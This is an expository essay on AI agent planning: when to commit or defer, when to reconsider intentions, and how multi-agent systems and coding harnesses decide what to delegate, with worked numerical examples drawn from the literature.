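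Letting an actor return an impossible subgoal works only if the actor detects the problem. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the actor subgoals that it could not carry out from where it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol correctly handed control back in its first response only 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added relevant facts about the situation, supplied by Anthropic's Opus-5, the figure rose to 94.5%. Adding irrelevant text or randomly chosen facts made almost no difference. Without the relevant facts, a model free to return an impossible subgoal at first behaved much like a blindly committed agent, apparently because it had misjudged its situation.

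In 85% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, the planner and the actor disagreed about the state of the environment at least once. Disagreement was common in general, so this doesn't show that it caused all those failures. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol, for example, disagreed at 41.6% of handovers when they worked from images. But correcting disagreements did help on MiniGrid, a set of tasks in a simple grid world. Li and colleagues had a program compare the two models' descriptions at each handover and, if they conflicted, pause the task and ask both models to look again. This raised the success rate of one pair of models from 38.6% to 54.4%.

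Writing a plan in advance also lets a person read and approve it before the agent acts, whether or not the plan improves the agent's success rate.

### Keeping a plan after its reasons have gone

The obvious objection is that an agent shouldn't keep to a plan when its reasons for it no longer hold. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", a judgment based on what the agent knows so far. He saw no general reason to act on the intention if the agent turns out to be wrong about the situation. If the workshop agent chose the university room because it was the cheapest, keeping it once the hotel is cheaper looks merely stubborn.

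Bratman agrees that some new information requires reconsidering a plan. Someone who learns that they can't do what they intended has to reconsider, but someone who finds another reason to do it usually doesn't. The disputed cases lie between these. In one of his examples, a person has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, but finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might not change the decision. Even if it would, the better evening might not be worth the time and trouble, especially if other plans depend on the first choice.

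Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie, which arrives with a new picture tube for a faulty computer display. If the contrast is simply turned down, adjusting it is so much cheaper than fitting the tube that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, and repair is slightly better, the robot may spend so long working this out that it would have done better to replace the tube and move on to the next job. In another case, the robot ignores a slightly better spare it finds on site. It would have chosen that spare had it stopped to think, but the improvement was too small to justify the deliberation.

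The agent often can't tell which case it is in without doing the thinking it wants to avoid. Bratman therefore judges a habit of reconsidering or not by its long-term effects, and a single decision by whether it comes from a reasonable habit. Suppose twenty offers like the hotel's arrive while the agent is organising the workshop. Checking each one takes ten minutes, and one of them would save an hour. Checking them all would take 200 minutes to save 60, so an agent that ignores them all comes out 140 minutes ahead, even though it misses the good offer.

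The reply depends on those numbers. If each check took one minute, ignoring the offers would leave the agent 40 minutes worse off. A language model can compare two rooms in seconds, so the argument from limited time is weaker for it in a case this simple. Speed weakens the argument from coordination much less, because the caterer still has to learn the new address and participants may have to change their hotels.

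The objection is harder to answer if the agent has already noticed, without extra effort, that the hotel is better even after counting all the disruption. Keeping the room because the policy is generally good then resembles what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a useful rule even where breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman tries to avoid this by limiting his defence to cases in which the agent acts from habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. Edward McClennen has suggested a view without this limit. Bratman thinks his own view is better for reflective beings like people, but conjectures that McClennen's may be more appropriate for designing artificial planners. That seems plausible, since a designer has to choose a policy before any particular case comes up.

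David Gauthier goes further, in a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*. He holds that keeping a commitment can be rational even when the agent expects an alternative to turn out better from that point on, as long as it expects to do better by committing and following through than it would have done without committing. Suppose the managers of a hall reserve their only free date for organisers they trust not to cancel. The agent secures the date and later finds a slightly cheaper room. Switching would now save money, but the agent would never have got the date if it had been the kind that switches.

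In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman responds to a sceptical challenge developed by Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny. He concedes that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why a plan should bind someone in a particular case. He adds that consistent, coherent and stable plans are part of what it takes for a planning agent to govern itself, including over time. Even so, he defends only a "modest" conservatism about plans. The designer of a scheduling agent may not need the added argument, because for design purposes it is enough that agents with the policy do better overall. But the designer still has to decide in advance whether an agent may make an exception when it has enough time to see that the policy is about to fail.

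## The case for weighing the value of waiting each time

An agent can decide when to make each choice individually, rather than favoring early or late commitment in general. To do this, it compares what it expects from choosing now with what it expects from choosing later.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent has to choose an action a without knowing which state of the world, s, it is in. P(s) is the probability it gives to each state, and U(a, s) is the value of the action in that state. If the agent chooses now, the best value it can expect is

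maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

If it waits, it receives an observation o, revises its probabilities and then takes the action that looks best. With a waiting cost of c, it can expect

Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | o) U(a, s) − c.

The agent should wait if the second number is larger. Before c is subtracted, the second number is never smaller than the first, because an agent that waits can ignore what it hears and do what it would have done without waiting. So waiting is a mistake only when c is larger than the value of the answer.

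Suppose that holding the workshop on the right date is worth 100, and holding it on the wrong date, without the main speaker, is worth 40. The agent thinks the right date is 12 May with probability 0.6 and 26 May with probability 0.4. Announcing 12 May now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, and announcing 26 May has an expected value of 64. If the agent waits for the speaker's reply, it will pick the right date, but higher fares and a narrower choice of halls reduce the value by 10, to 90. The agent should wait, because knowing the reply raises the expected value by 24 and the delay lowers it by only 10.

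Small changes to the facts can reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Choose now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 90 |
| 12 May is right with probability 0.9 | 94 | 90 |
| The wrong date is worth 95 | 98 | 90 |
| Waiting costs 30 | 76 | 70 |
| The reply is only a hint, correct 80% of the time | 76 | 78 |

The speaker may also fail to reply. Suppose a reply comes this week with probability q, and the agent picks 12 May if none comes. Waiting then gives 76 + 24q − 10, which beats 76 only if q is above about 0.42. After a week without a reply, the agent should repeat the comparison with new numbers, because a speaker who has missed one deadline may be less likely to meet the next, and other groups may be booking the remaining halls. An agent that holds everything back for three weeks has probably made the comparison only once.

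*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that have to make an irreversible choice from noisy observations. In two quite different mathematical models of the decision, delay is the best strategy when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is fairly small. Such a system can also act while undecided. For example, a robot may steer so that it can still reach several targets with limited effort. Its movements then affect both what it learns and how much effort each target will take to reach later.

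Language-model agents face the same comparison when they can check something or ask someone before acting. In one problem from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a prize is in one of several boxes, and the agent knows the probability for each box. It can commit to a box or first check one, but each check multiplies the value of the prize by a factor γ < 1. With two boxes at 0.6 and 0.4, committing to the likelier box immediately is worth 0.6 of the prize on average. Checking either box first reveals where the prize is and leaves γ of its value, so the agent should check if γ is above 0.6.

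An agent that asks the user whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold ignores how much a mistake matters. The workshop agent is 60% confident both in the original example and when the wrong date is worth 95, but it should wait in the first case and choose at once in the second, where a mistake loses so little. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user. They tested this method on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions were a heavy burden. Even matching them is useful, because the method needs no tuning for each new task.

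### Bookings that the agent can switch

So far, the agent has had to live with its choice. Suppose instead that it can book 12 May at once and later move everything to 26 May for a fee f. With probability 0.4 it has guessed wrong, so it pays the fee and still gets the right date. Booking at once is then worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − f) = 100 − 0.4f.

This beats the 90 from waiting as long as f is below 25. With a fee of 10, for example, booking at once gives 96, even with a 40% chance that the agent will have to move the workshop. If the fee is above 25, the agent should wait. If the fee is above 60, an agent that booked the wrong date should keep it, because switching gives 100 − f, which is less than the 40 it gets by keeping the date. Booking at once is then worth 76, the same as when the agent can't switch.

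A low cancellation fee therefore favors committing early, even if the agent is quite likely to be wrong. But the agent has to add up the fees for everything that depends on the choice. If the hall, the travel agent and the caterer each charge 20 for a change of date, each fee is below 25, but together they come to 60, so the agent should wait. The total also tends to grow once delegates have started work.

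### When to reopen a choice

An agent that has already chosen faces a similar question, except that it must weigh the effort of further thinking instead of the drawbacks of a delay. When a hotel offers the workshop agent a cheaper room, the agent can compare the two rooms or carry on with its plan.

Wooldridge and Parsons (1999), in *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered*, defined what it would mean to get this right. As Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, restate the definition, an optimal agent always deliberates when deliberation will change its intentions and never does so when it won't. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, set out the underlying model. A control function M chooses at each moment between deliberating and acting, and a function D gives the intentions that the agent would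 have after deliberating. For an agent with beliefs b and intentions i, the definition amounts to

M(b, i) = deliberate if and only if D(b, i) ≠ i.

The agent should compare the rooms if doing so would lead it to switch from the room it has to the hotel, but otherwise the comparison wastes time.

This works as a standard for judging an agent afterwards, but the agent usually can't find out what D would give without deliberating. The definition also ignores how much a change is worth. An agent that spends an hour finding a way to save five minutes has deliberated optimally by this definition, because its intentions changed.

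Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* addresses both problems by adapting a model from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as an action with its own value. That value is the expected improvement in the agent's next action minus the loss from time spent thinking. The agent deliberates if the value is positive and otherwise takes the next step in its plan. In the earlier example, one of twenty offers would save an hour, so a ten-minute check is worth 60 ÷ 20 − 10 = −7 minutes on average, and the agent skips it. In a simulated grid world, Schut and Wooldridge's agents outperformed agents with fixed policies, but they needed advance information about how their world tended to change.

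An average over all the offers is crude, because some look much more promising than others. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), proposes a rule for picking out the promising ones. The agent reopens an intention when a rival option is sufficiently better on at least one dimension that costs almost nothing to check. Cariani calls these dimensions "known determinants" of how desirable an option is. For a determinant dᵢ with its own threshold τᵢ, the condition is

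dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ.

Suppose the workshop agent's thresholds are a saving of €1,000 and a walk from the station that is at least a kilometre shorter. The hotel saves only €300, but it is next to the station and the university room is two kilometres away, so the agent compares the rooms properly.

Cariani rejects the more obvious rule of reopening a choice whenever a rival is much better overall. Deliberation is how the agent works out how good each option is overall, so doing this first as a test would save the agent no work. He also limits the comparison to options that answer the same question. The agent compares the hotel with the room it has booked, not with the caterer. If the plan doesn't yet answer the question, ordinary planning will deal with it later.

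The saving can be large. Suppose the agent can read each offer's price and location instantly, and these rule out eighteen of the twenty offers without ruling out any it should have kept. Checking the other two takes ten minutes each and saves an hour in total, so the agent saves 40 minutes compared with one that ignores every offer. It still saves time as long as reading each offer takes less than two minutes.

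Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built an earlier agent that used a narrower version of the rule. It operated in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes, and it reconsidered its choice when another hole was worth more points by a set margin. Cariani points out that this goes wrong when the agent needs just one more point to reach a target, because it should then consider a nearby hole even if that hole is worth few points. His solution is to make reaching the target a determinant too.

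The rule can still miss good options. A hotel that is €900 cheaper, 900 metres closer and slightly better in every other way would fail both of the workshop agent's tests, though it is probably the better choice. Somebody also has to set the thresholds. Cariani leaves comparing his rule with the alternatives to future simulations.

An agent also needs a way to detect, with little computation, that its current plan is failing, whether or not a rival plan has appeared. Parsons and colleagues illustrate this with Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from two rooms in a factory. Its navigation software rates the current route from 0 to 1 ten times a second, and a separate deliberator can reconsider the robot's intentions when the rating drops. On the way to room A, Milou finds the main door closed, and the rating falls to 0. The software finds another way in, but this route goes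 through a cluttered corridor and rates only 0.2, so the deliberator sends Milou to room B first.

When Milou comes back, the door is still closed and the rating drops again. The deliberator reconsiders, finds no alternative, and keeps its intention to go to room A. By Wooldridge and Parsons's definition, this deliberation was a mistake because it changed nothing. But the same kind of drop had been a good reason to reconsider a few minutes earlier. Any trigger that takes little computation will sometimes fire when reconsidering changes nothing, and as Cariani notes, an agent with a perfect trigger would not need to deliberate at all.

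### Dropping a subpolicy partway through

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved a result about when an agent should abandon a course of action in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards how to act in each state. Their agents choose among "options", subpolicies that can run for many steps. Each option has a set of states in which it can start, a rule for acting and a condition for stopping. "Walk to the hallway" could be an option for a robot in a building.

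An agent that has to finish every subpolicy it starts can't respond to anything it meets on the way. Sutton and colleagues let it reconsider at every step. Q(s, o) is the total reward that the agent expects if it is in state s, continues with subpolicy o until o stops, and then chooses as usual. V(s) is the total it expects if it chooses afresh in state s. The agent drops the subpolicy when

Q(s, o) < V(s).

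Sutton and colleagues proved that, from every starting state, an agent with this rule can expect at least as much reward as one that finishes every subpolicy. It can expect strictly more from any starting state where there is some chance that it will interrupt one. An agent that interrupts a single subpolicy and afterwards finishes all the others behaves exactly like one that never interrupts, until the interruption. At that point, its expected total reward rises from Q(s, o) to V(s). The same argument applies to a second interruption, then a third, and in the limit to an agent that always follows the rule.

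In one example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses a plane using seven subpolicies, each heading straight for a different landmark. The agent takes 600 steps if it goes all the way to each landmark, and 474 if it may interrupt a subpolicy early and cut the corner. The best possible route takes 425. Sutton and colleagues point out that this improvement takes almost no extra computation, because the agent already has the values from its planning and only has to compare them. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* later extended the method to agents that maximise average reward per step.

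The theorem seems to favor constant reconsideration, but it counts only rewards from the environment. Suppose choosing afresh also costs η in computing time. If continuing is worth 50, choosing afresh is worth 52 and η is 5, then an agent that drops the subpolicy ends up with 47 and has lost 3. The guarantee returns if the agent includes these costs in its values and drops a subpolicy only when

Q(s, o) < V(s) − η.

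The gain from switching therefore has to exceed a penalty for deliberating. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) built this requirement into agents that learned their own subpolicies, including when to end them. Without a penalty, the agents came to end every subpolicy after a single step, because they had no reason to commit for longer. With a penalty, continuing is worthwhile because a subpolicy that lasts ten steps spreads the penalty over all ten.

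Harb and colleagues looked closely at Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. With a deliberation cost, the agent kept to one subpolicy for long stretches and ended it mainly at intersections, where it had a choice of direction. One cost setting beat no cost in all four games they tried, raising the score from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 1,950 to 5,400 in Asterix. But the size of the cost mattered a lot. In Hero, the agent scored 2,625 with no cost, 20,100 with the best setting and 0 with the worst.

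### The cost of deciding when to decide

An agent that weighs every choice spends time on the weighing. It could first consider whether the weighing is worthwhile, then whether that question is worth considering, and so on with no obvious place to stop. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that Milou's best rule for reconsidering depends on its surroundings, so choosing the rule may require more deliberation at a higher level. They call the result a "tower of meta-controllers", an idea they take from Wooldridge and Parsons.

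Calculating the best action for every situation in advance becomes impractical as problems grow. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried this in a simplified Tileworld, where the agent only has to walk to a hole. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares and each square may or may not have a hole, which makes n² × 2^(n²) possible states. A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states, a 5 × 5 grid has more than 800 million, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶. They put the limit for direct calculation at a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid. Approximations still did better than a simpler belief-desire-intention agent on a 7 × 7 grid, but did worse than it on a 20 × 20 grid.

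Defenders of case-by-case weighing can reply that the agent can stop at the first level of the tower if it uses a quick estimate to make the decision there. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella, 2002) describes a planner that starts with rough plans and gradually fills in their details. Each rough plan has a range of possible values, which narrows as the plan becomes more detailed, but every plan loses value as time passes. A separate module uses statistics from earlier planning to predict when further work will no longer be worthwhile.

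For example, suppose a rough plan is worth between 50 and 90, and the agent values it at the midpoint, 70. Another round of planning would narrow the range to between 62 and 84, with a midpoint of 73, but the delay would reduce that value by 5. The result, 68, is less than 70, so the agent should stop planning. In Boella's account, the partial plan it has then becomes its intention. Bratman treats intentions as a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. For Boella, an agent is committed to a plan simply because the expected gain from looking for a better one no longer exceeds the loss from delay.

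This reply gives up part of the original claim. At some level the agent follows a rule without weighing it, and the best defence of such a rule is Bratman's defence of habits, that they work well in the long run. The remaining disagreement with Bratman is about how much the rule should take into account. Cariani's rule has the agent consider a few facts that take almost no effort to check, rather than ignore all rival offers.

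An agent can also do most of the computation for this weighing during training, so that when it acts it only has to consult what it has learned. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) applies this to the cost of switching between subpolicies. Its agent learns a separate cost for each subpolicy in each state, instead of using one fixed η. The target for this cost is how much better the current subpolicy is than the best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good. The agent therefore tends to keep a subpolicy that is clearly the best, but is free to leave one that isn't. The cost has to be trained separately, because an agent that only maximises reward minus the cost learns to set the cost to zero.

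Ammoura and colleagues tested the method on Pinball, a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. They moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, their agent reached it 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost and 15% for one whose cost depended on how long a subpolicy had been running. Results varied widely across the ten training runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate navigation task, the agent with the duration-based cost kept to each subpolicy for 27 steps on average and took 69 steps to reach the goal. Ammoura and colleagues' agent switched after about three steps and reached the goal in 19, so staying with a subpolicy longer was not an advantage in itself.

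A learned cost is only as reliable as the value estimates it is based on. Ammoura and colleagues' agent succeeded in 99% of episodes before the goal moved, so a drop to 52% is still large. As they note, estimates learned before a change can persist for a while afterward, and until the agent corrects them, it may keep following a subpolicy that is no longer the best.

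## Three views on handing subtasks to other agents

Sutton and colleagues' agent can switch subpolicies with almost no extra computation, because both belong to the same agent and act on the same state. When an agent hands a subtask to another agent, however, the delegate starts with whatever the delegator tells it, and the delegator learns only what the delegate reports or what it inspects itself. Builders of language-model agents disagree about when to delegate. Some prefer to keep the work in one agent, some delegate widely, and others would delegate only work whose result someone can check.

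### Keeping the work in one agent

The best-known argument against delegation is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It considers an orchestrator that splits a task among subagents and combines their results. The task is to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent has to build the moving background, and the other has to build a bird that the player can move up and down. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine the two.

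Yan recommends giving each subagent the full trace, the complete record of what the earlier agent read, wrote and did. He thinks sending the original request along with the subtask isn't enough. By the time an orchestrator divides a task, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and looked things up, and any detail from those steps may affect what a subtask means.

Even then, the bird and the background may have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is drawing, although both now know what they are copying. Each subagent had to adopt a style to draw anything, though nobody deliberately chose one. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". This is a harder problem than setting the date of the workshop, because the organising agent at least knows it has to settle the date before its delegates start.

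Yan's default is therefore a single agent that works through the task in sequence and can see all its earlier decisions. On a long task, its history may outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Yan suggests having another model compress the history into key events and decisions, but admits this is hard to get right. A single agent can therefore lose track of a decision too. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a summary drops a constraint, the agent gets no warning and builds its later reasoning on the mistake.

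Ten months later, Yan (2026) revised the position in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition now had several agents working on one task, usually with one making all the changes and the others advising. One of the advising agents reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes. About 58% of these bugs are severe.

Yan gives two reasons why the reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does, and may question an insecure design that the user asked for. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, and the coding agent may have been working for hours. The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge to reject comments that conflict with the user's wishes. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Yan's earlier advice because the reviewer changes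 nothing, so its unstated assumptions don't end up in the product unless the coding agent accepts them.

Cognition also let a small, fast model call a stronger one for help. This worked poorly at first because the small model couldn't identify when it needed help or what to request. Sending the stronger model the full context was a reasonable fix for part of the problem. The arrangement worked much better with two strong models.

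Cognition has since built a system, described in *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), in which one Devin divides a large job among others, each with its own virtual machine. Some of these delegates change code in parallel, but the suggested jobs already come in separate pieces, such as testing each page of an application or auditing each software package. Yan reports that the managing agents still gave overly detailed instructions despite having little knowledge of the code, and assumed that their delegates had the same context they did. He continues to regard free negotiation among large groups of agents as mostly a distraction.

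### Delegating widely

The best case for delegation comes from research, where an agent can't predict which leads will matter. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) appeared the day after Yan's first article. It describes a lead agent that works as follows:

1. It plans its approach and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.
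2. It creates subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a research task.
3. Each subagent searches, evaluates what it finds, searches again where there are gaps, and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy.
5. When it has enough, it passes everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

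The lead agent defers commitment between rounds, choosing the next subtasks only after reading the previous round's results. Within a round it is committed, because it waits for every subagent to finish and can't redirect any of them.

Anthropic's early system had much the same problem as Yan's imaginary one. When given a brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded with better briefs, which now state an objective, an output format, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends.

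The lead agent also needed guidance on how much to delegate, because early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Its instructions now suggest one agent and 3–10 tool calls for finding a fact, two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split up the work and found the answer, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

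These were models from 2025, and the group had more tokens to use. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic accepts this and argues that delegation is a good way to use more tokens than fit in one agent's context. It also says that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to tasks where the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which it says includes most coding tasks. Anthropic and Yan therefore had fairly similar views on coding in June 2025.

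### The orchestrator's choice

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give the choice a formal definition. At each step, an orchestrator picks from a set of actions that includes

A_env ∪ {Delegate(Φ), Finish(y)}.

A_env contains ordinary actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. Delegate(Φ) gives a subtask to a subagent with specification Φ, and Finish(y) ends the work with answer y. The orchestrator should follow the policy that maximises

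E[1{success} − λ · cost].

The term 1{success} equals 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise. The cost may include tokens, tool calls, time or money, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an agent working alone has an 80% chance of success at a cost of 4 units, and delegating would raise this to 90% at a cost of 15. With λ = 0.005, working alone is worth 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 and delegating is worth 0.90 − 0.075 = 0.825, so the agent should delegate. With λ = 0.01, the values are 0.76 and 0.75, so it should work alone.

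Ruan and colleagues specify each subagent by four things:

Φ = (I, C, T, M).

I is the instruction, including what counts as success. C is the context the subagent receives, T is its set of tools, and M is the model that runs it. For the workshop, I might be "find a hall for 40 people on 12 May", and C might include the budget and the fact that one participant uses a wheelchair. T could be a web browser with no way to pay, and M could be a cheap model.

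Much of Ruan and colleagues' disagreement with Yan is about the context, C. Yan would include the full trace, whereas they have the orchestrator select only what the subtask needs, because irrelevant details can distract the subagent. Limiting the tools, T, can support Yan's later rule that only one agent makes changes, for example by giving a reviewer no tools that can edit files.

In Ruan and colleagues' own system, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it must create a subagent for even the smallest job. This restriction may help prevent what Zhu and colleagues call "pseudo-orchestration", in which a supposed orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a decomposition that others could carry out. Zhu and colleagues' system commits earlier, because a model writes the whole graph of subtasks and dependencies before an ordinary scheduling program runs it.

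Using Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Ruan and colleagues' system solved 80.0% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, on the first attempt. The best alternative solved 66.1%. But when both used DeepSeek-V3.2, a much simpler coding agent solved 84% of a set of software repairs and their system solved 76%. Ruan and colleagues also had a model revise the orchestrator's instructions based on the results and costs of earlier runs. This raised the success rate on GAIA by about three percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5%, so an orchestrator can learn something about when delegation is worthwhile.

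### Delegating only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues consider a more demanding setting, in which agents with different owners bid for work. Anthropic's subagents are all copies of its own models, but in an open market the delegate may be careless or dishonest. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments with their proposed framework.

Their rule, which they call "contract-first decomposition", is that the delegator keeps dividing a task until an available check, such as an automated test, can verify the result of each piece.

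For example, nobody can check precisely whether a delegate has "arranged good catering". The workshop agent could divide this into getting three written quotes for 40 lunches, confirming that each menu has a vegan option, and ordering the cheapest lunch that qualifies. Each piece has a clear test, though none covers whether the food is good. For results that depend on taste, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to state preferences and give repeated feedback.

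Verifiability is one of eleven attributes that they use to describe a task. If it is high, the delegator can use an agent that it doesn't trust; otherwise, it needs a trusted delegate or intensive supervision. Their example of low verifiability is open-ended research, which is the work that Anthropic delegates. Another attribute is how much background the task requires. A delegate that needs a lot of background may see private information, which gives the delegator a reason not to share the full trace that Yan recommends.

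Delegating any subtask also adds the work of negotiating, drawing up the contract, checking the result and reasoning about all of this. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a "complexity floor", below which the agent skips the delegation procedure and has the work done directly. Tasks below the floor are short and predictable, with little at stake. If the workshop agent can ask a participant about allergies in three minutes, but would need four to write a brief and check the reply, delegation loses time even if the delegate answers instantly.

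The floor limits how far contract-first decomposition can go. Each division adds another contract and another check, so a piece may become too small to be worth delegating before it becomes easy to verify. The delegator might as well do that piece itself, which is what Yan would have advised from the start.

Before choosing a decomposition, the delegator draws up several and gets estimates of each one's chance of success, cost and duration. It keeps the rejected ones in its context in case circumstances change. The workshop agent might choose a university hall with a separate caterer but keep the option of a conference hotel that supplies both. Its delegates get definite instructions, and if the hall becomes unavailable, the agent doesn't have to start planning again. But the estimates can go out of date, and the hotel may be full by the time the agent needs it.

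Tomašev and colleagues list nine triggers that may lead a delegator to change its arrangements. External triggers come from the delegator or the surroundings, and internal ones come from how the delegated work is going.

| Kind | Trigger | Example from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| External | The task changes | Attendance rises from 40 to 60 |
| External | Someone cancels the task | The participants decide to meet online |
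| External | A resource becomes unavailable or more expensive | The booking site goes down |
| External | A more urgent task needs the same resources | The speaker's flight is cancelled |
| External | A security system detects harmful behaviour | The delegate tries to copy the participants' payment details |
| Internal | The delegate performs below the agreed level | It promised quotes daily but has sent none |
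| Internal | The delegate exceeds its budget or needs more | It has used up its paid searches |
| Internal | An intermediate result fails a check | The proposed hall seats only 25 |
| Internal | The delegate stops responding | It ignores two messages |

The delegator then looks for the cause and decides how quickly to act. It can adjust the delegate's settings, give the subtask to someone else, or redo the whole decomposition. The response depends largely on whether the action can be reversed. The delegator can automatically reassign a failed search for halls to another agent, but it should stop the work or ask a person if an important, irreversible payment goes wrong.

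An agent that responds to every trigger may pass a subtask back and forth between two barely competent delegates. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a waiting period before agents can bid again, or fees that rise with frequent re-delegation. These have much the same purpose as the deliberation cost that kept Harb and colleagues' agents from ending every subpolicy after one step.

### Working rules in Codex and Claude Code

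A harness is the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions in two widely used coding harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, as they stood in October 2026.

In Codex, the main agent may create subagents only if the user or the applicable instruction files explicitly ask for them. A request for thorough research doesn't count. Once it has permission, the agent first makes a short plan and identifies which tasks block its next step. It does those tasks itself, along with anything urgent, tightly coupled to other work or too difficult to delegate well. It delegates concrete, self-contained subtasks that can run alongside its own work, and gives each coding subagent a separate set of files to edit.

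The rule about blocking work follows from arithmetic. Suppose two jobs would each take either agent ten minutes, and briefing a delegate and reviewing its work takes three. If the main agent can do nothing until a job is finished, delegating that job adds three minutes to the whole task. If it can do the other job in the meantime, delegating saves seven minutes.

Claude Code's instructions focus on the information lost in delegation. A new subagent knows only its brief, and the main agent sees only a summary of the subagent's work. A subagent also states its mistakes as confidently as its findings, and it tends to confirm any hypothesis the main agent gives it. The general rule is therefore "When in doubt, don't spawn." The main agent should delegate independent work or reading that spans several files, but do jobs itself when they need only a handful of tool calls. If it can't write a clear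 brief, it doesn't understand the task well enough to delegate it.

Claude Code and Codex contain elements of all three views. Claude Code can create a "fork", a copy of the main agent that inherits the whole conversation, which is close to Yan's full trace. For an independent review, the main agent supplies the code without its own conclusions, much like Cognition's clean-context reviewer. Both harnesses support parallel delegates, as Anthropic's research system does, and the advice about small jobs works like a complexity floor. The rules on checking are looser than in contract-first decomposition. Codex's main agent quickly reviews a delegate's changes but doesn't need a precise test before delegating.

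The study doesn't test whether these rules improve delegation. On Park and colleagues' 100 coding and command-line tasks, a harness with little more than a command line was about as accurate as Codex or Claude Code and often cost half as much. Those tasks were much shorter than typical real sessions, so delegation had little chance to help.

### How separable each view takes subtasks to be

Park and colleagues also measured how much of an agent's work could run in parallel. They had a model label which earlier outputs each step depended on, and used the labels to build a dependency graph for each session. Sessions with fewer than 25,000 tokens of context averaged 1.3 steps per level of the graph, and those with more than 100,000 averaged 2.7. Even the longer sessions would therefore have kept fewer than three agents busy at once on average. The graph records only which outputs a step uses,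 so it would count drawing a bird and drawing a background as independent if neither agent looked at the other's drawing, even if the two needed the same style.

Yan assumes that such hidden connections are common whenever subtasks produce parts of the same thing, and that nobody can list them all in advance. On this view, subtasks are separable if they only return information, or if earlier decisions have already settled what they share. For example, replacing one icon library with another across a hundred pages is easy to divide because someone has already chosen the new icons. Giving the delegates separate files doesn't make their subtasks separable, since the bird and the background could easily be in separate files.

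Anthropic assumes that the lines of inquiry in a research task address the same question but don't need one another's results within the same round. This is plausible for the board member search, because knowing one company's board is little help in finding another's. Anthropic also assumes that the lead agent can notice overlaps and gaps and correct them in the next round, with wasted tokens as the main loss.

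In Tomašev and colleagues' view, the delegator partly creates separability by dividing the work until each piece has its own test. This assumes that the tests also cover how the pieces must fit together. The bird could move up and down as required, and the background could have green pipes that register collisions, yet the two might not look like parts of the same game. The delegator could specify a common style in both contracts, but only if it had noticed beforehand that the two subtasks had to match in style.

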